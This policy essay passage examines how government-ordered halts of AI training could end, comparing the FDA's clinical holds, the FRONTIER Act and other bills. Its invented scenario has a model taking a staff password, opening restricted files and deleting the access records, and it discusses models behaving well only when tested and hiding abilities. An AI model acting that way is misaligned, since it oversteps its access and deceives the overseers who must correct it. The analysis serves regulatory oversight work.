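*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an earlier scheme. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. All of them would wait until the model's developer had studied the problem and put safeguards in place. Each developer, the developers together, a shared auditor or a regulator could make the decision to resume. Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor came close to the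 best balance between effectiveness and what companies might accept.

They also suggested that the threshold for resuming might be higher than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. This makes sense because a model that failed by a small margin could otherwise pass after a minor adjustment and fail again a week later. A failed test also gives the auditor a specific reason for suspicion, much as a clinical hold follows a specific concern about a trial.

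*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors may be able to inspect a company without having the power to keep its training stopped.

### How an American order would end

None of the bills that would let the US government order a halt to dangerous AI is law. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed published rules for ending such an order. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That broadly means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

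The Secretary could issue a provisional order quickly, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. Each order would have to state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. A developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed, which is more than the FDA does for clinical holds.

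In other respects the bill favours the developer more than the FDA's rules do. The government would have to justify the halt at a hearing on a provisional order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The order would also expire if the Secretary did nothing, which carries the same danger as ending a clinical hold automatically when the FDA misses its deadline.

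The bill would also rule out Alaga and Schuett's suggestion of a higher threshold for resuming training. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the work no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had not met the criteria in the order. Training could therefore resume when the risk was just below the level that had stopped it.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these rules may change. Hashim and colleagues compare the revision with two newer proposals:

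| Proposal | Power to block | What is known about ending a block |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | The July text had expiry dates and criteria for lifting an order |
| MONITOR Act | Developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval would presumably end the block |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Secretary could block a release and issue emergency halting orders | Models would have to meet government safety standards |

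Their comparison does not describe procedures for lifting an order under the MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the safety standards were among them, the Secretary could halt a model more than a year before anyone knew what standards it had to meet.

Supporters of another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, have emphasised the power to stop. One of them, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compared control systems to a car's brakes in a report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. But an official who ends a shutdown order, unlike a driver who releases the brakes, needs a standard for deciding that it is safe to do so.

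Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if the risk were imminent and catastrophic, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). If this standard also decided when a halt ended, it would make training easier to resume.

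### An invented hold on a training run

Suppose Congress gave a new agency the FDA's powers over AI training. During a large reinforcement learning run, a model finds a staff password, uses it to open restricted files, and deletes the records of this access. The developer discovers this nine days later and reports it. The agency stops the run by telephone and on day 30 sends a letter listing four deficiencies.

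| Deficiency | Developer's response | How the agency could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model could reach a staff password | Removes passwords from the training system and isolates it | Hire testers to try to break out |
| Staff missed the deletion for nine days | Keeps records that the model cannot alter, with automatic alerts | Delete records without warning and time the reaction |
| Nobody knows why the model hid its actions | Blames training tasks that rewarded concealment, and removes them | Train small models with and without those tasks |
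| The model may behave well only when it recognises a test | Runs new tests disguised as ordinary work | No agreed method |

The developer files a complete response on day 90. The agency must answer within 30 days, but the run stays stopped if the agency misses this deadline. On day 120, the agency replaces the full hold with a partial one. The remaining training would take 100 days without interruption, and the agency orders a pause for review after 1, 10 and 40 percent of it is complete.

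The procedure works well for the password and the missing records, because those defects are specific, the repairs are ordinary engineering, and the agency can test the repairs without trusting the developer. It works less well for the concealment, because small models may not learn to hide things the way a large one does.

The procedure does not work for the disguised tests. The FDA can ask in its letter for a nine-month animal study, which laboratories know how to run. The AI agency could ask for "more evidence", a standard as vague as the one OpenAI set for its largest run. Or it could name a particular test, and the developer might then train the model until it passed. The model might have learned to behave well in general, or only to recognise that kind of test. In either case the developer's response would be complete, because it addressed every item in the letter, but the agency would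 still have to decide whether training could resume.

It is also unclear what the agency has stopped. A drug on hold stays the same drug, but an AI developer could abandon the halted training run and start another with slightly different data. The July FRONTIER Act would partly address this by extending an order to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provided otherwise. However, a new model built independently with the same methods could fall outside the order and still share the fault.

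The developer would keep working during the hold. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could use a pause to stockpile training data, and that human researchers would keep making models more efficient. After 120 days, the same amount of computing power might produce a more capable model than the one described in the developer's response. The agency should therefore limit both the computing power and the model's measured abilities at each stage, and stop the run if it exceeds either limit.

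Reviews are also slow. If each of the three took 30 days, they would add 90 days to the 120 the run had already lost. The total delay of 210 days, about seven months, equals the lead that Finke assumes American models have over Chinese ones. Shorter reviews would help, but only if the agency had enough skilled staff, and the companies it regulates would be trying to hire the same people.

If the agency missed a deadline, it could let the developer run safety experiments and the smallest stage of training while it finished the review. That would put some pressure on the agency without allowing the whole training run to resume. This would be a poor rule for a model that had already escaped its developer's control, because even a small experiment would require running the model.

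### Is AI training too different?

The most basic objection to borrowing from nuclear power and medicine is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. Engineers can calculate whether a crack will spread through a steel vessel, and doctors can count how many patients fall ill, but nobody can calculate whether a training run will produce a model that deceives its developer.

Nuclear regulators also began without good measures of risk. Dozens of American reactors were already running when the US government published its first thorough estimate of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975. Regulators had relied on large safety margins, strong containment buildings and distance from cities. Doctors testing a new drug in people for the first time have only animal results to go on, so they usually start with a low dose and a few patients. In both fields, people who could not measure the danger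 well took smaller steps and prepared for failure. The 2026 pauses led OpenAI to do some of the same, by isolating its training systems and planning smaller runs.

But regulators in those fields could learn from accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island led to better operator training, and deaths in gene therapy trials have led to lower doses. The AI Futures Project argues that assessments of existential risk have to look ahead, because an irreversible failure leaves nobody able to correct the rules. The analogy is therefore good for incidents from which society can recover, such as stolen passwords and break-ins at other companies. It is much weaker for a model that could permanently escape human control, where the stricter standard of Barnett and Scher is easier to defend.

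Rivals are also a harder problem for AI. Other companies kept developing their leukaemia therapies while Juno's was on hold, which was good for patients if those therapies were safer. An AI halt can let a less careful company take the lead. Alaga and Schuett noted that a company that was behind might even try to trigger an industry-wide pause so that it could catch up.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States has more time than this suggests. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A halt could also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. These are one group's estimates, and a halt that relied on them should be short enough to still make sense if they are wrong. Applying a hold to every domestic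 developer with the same fault would remove the careless ones' advantage, but it would not affect foreign developers, which is the best argument for a treaty like Finke's.

Resuming training also differs from restarting a reactor, because a repaired reactor is supposed to return to the state its licence describes, while training is meant to change the model. Evidence about the model on the day it stopped therefore becomes less relevant as training continues. Drug trials suggest a partial solution. The FDA can limit how long treatment lasts, as it did with tradipitant, and an AI agency could likewise approve a limited amount of further training and then require new tests. Each approval would be more like a small new licence than the end of a halt, so the agency would need permanent staff inside the company.

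Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Human operators can do the same during inspections, and regulators have countered deceptive operators with evidence the operators did not control. The AI Futures Project proposes a similar approach for models that deliberately do badly in tests of ability. Auditors would give the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out skills it was hiding, and would search the company's records for signs that someone had trained it to underperform.

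Those methods are better at revealing hidden abilities than hidden intentions. Extra training can show that a model can write an attack program, but not whether it would use one when nobody was watching. An agency that can't tell whether it would should give little weight to good behaviour in tests and more to barriers that would hold if the model behaved badly. The barriers would have to get stronger as the model became more capable, and if testers could still break through them, the run should stay stopped however well the model had behaved.
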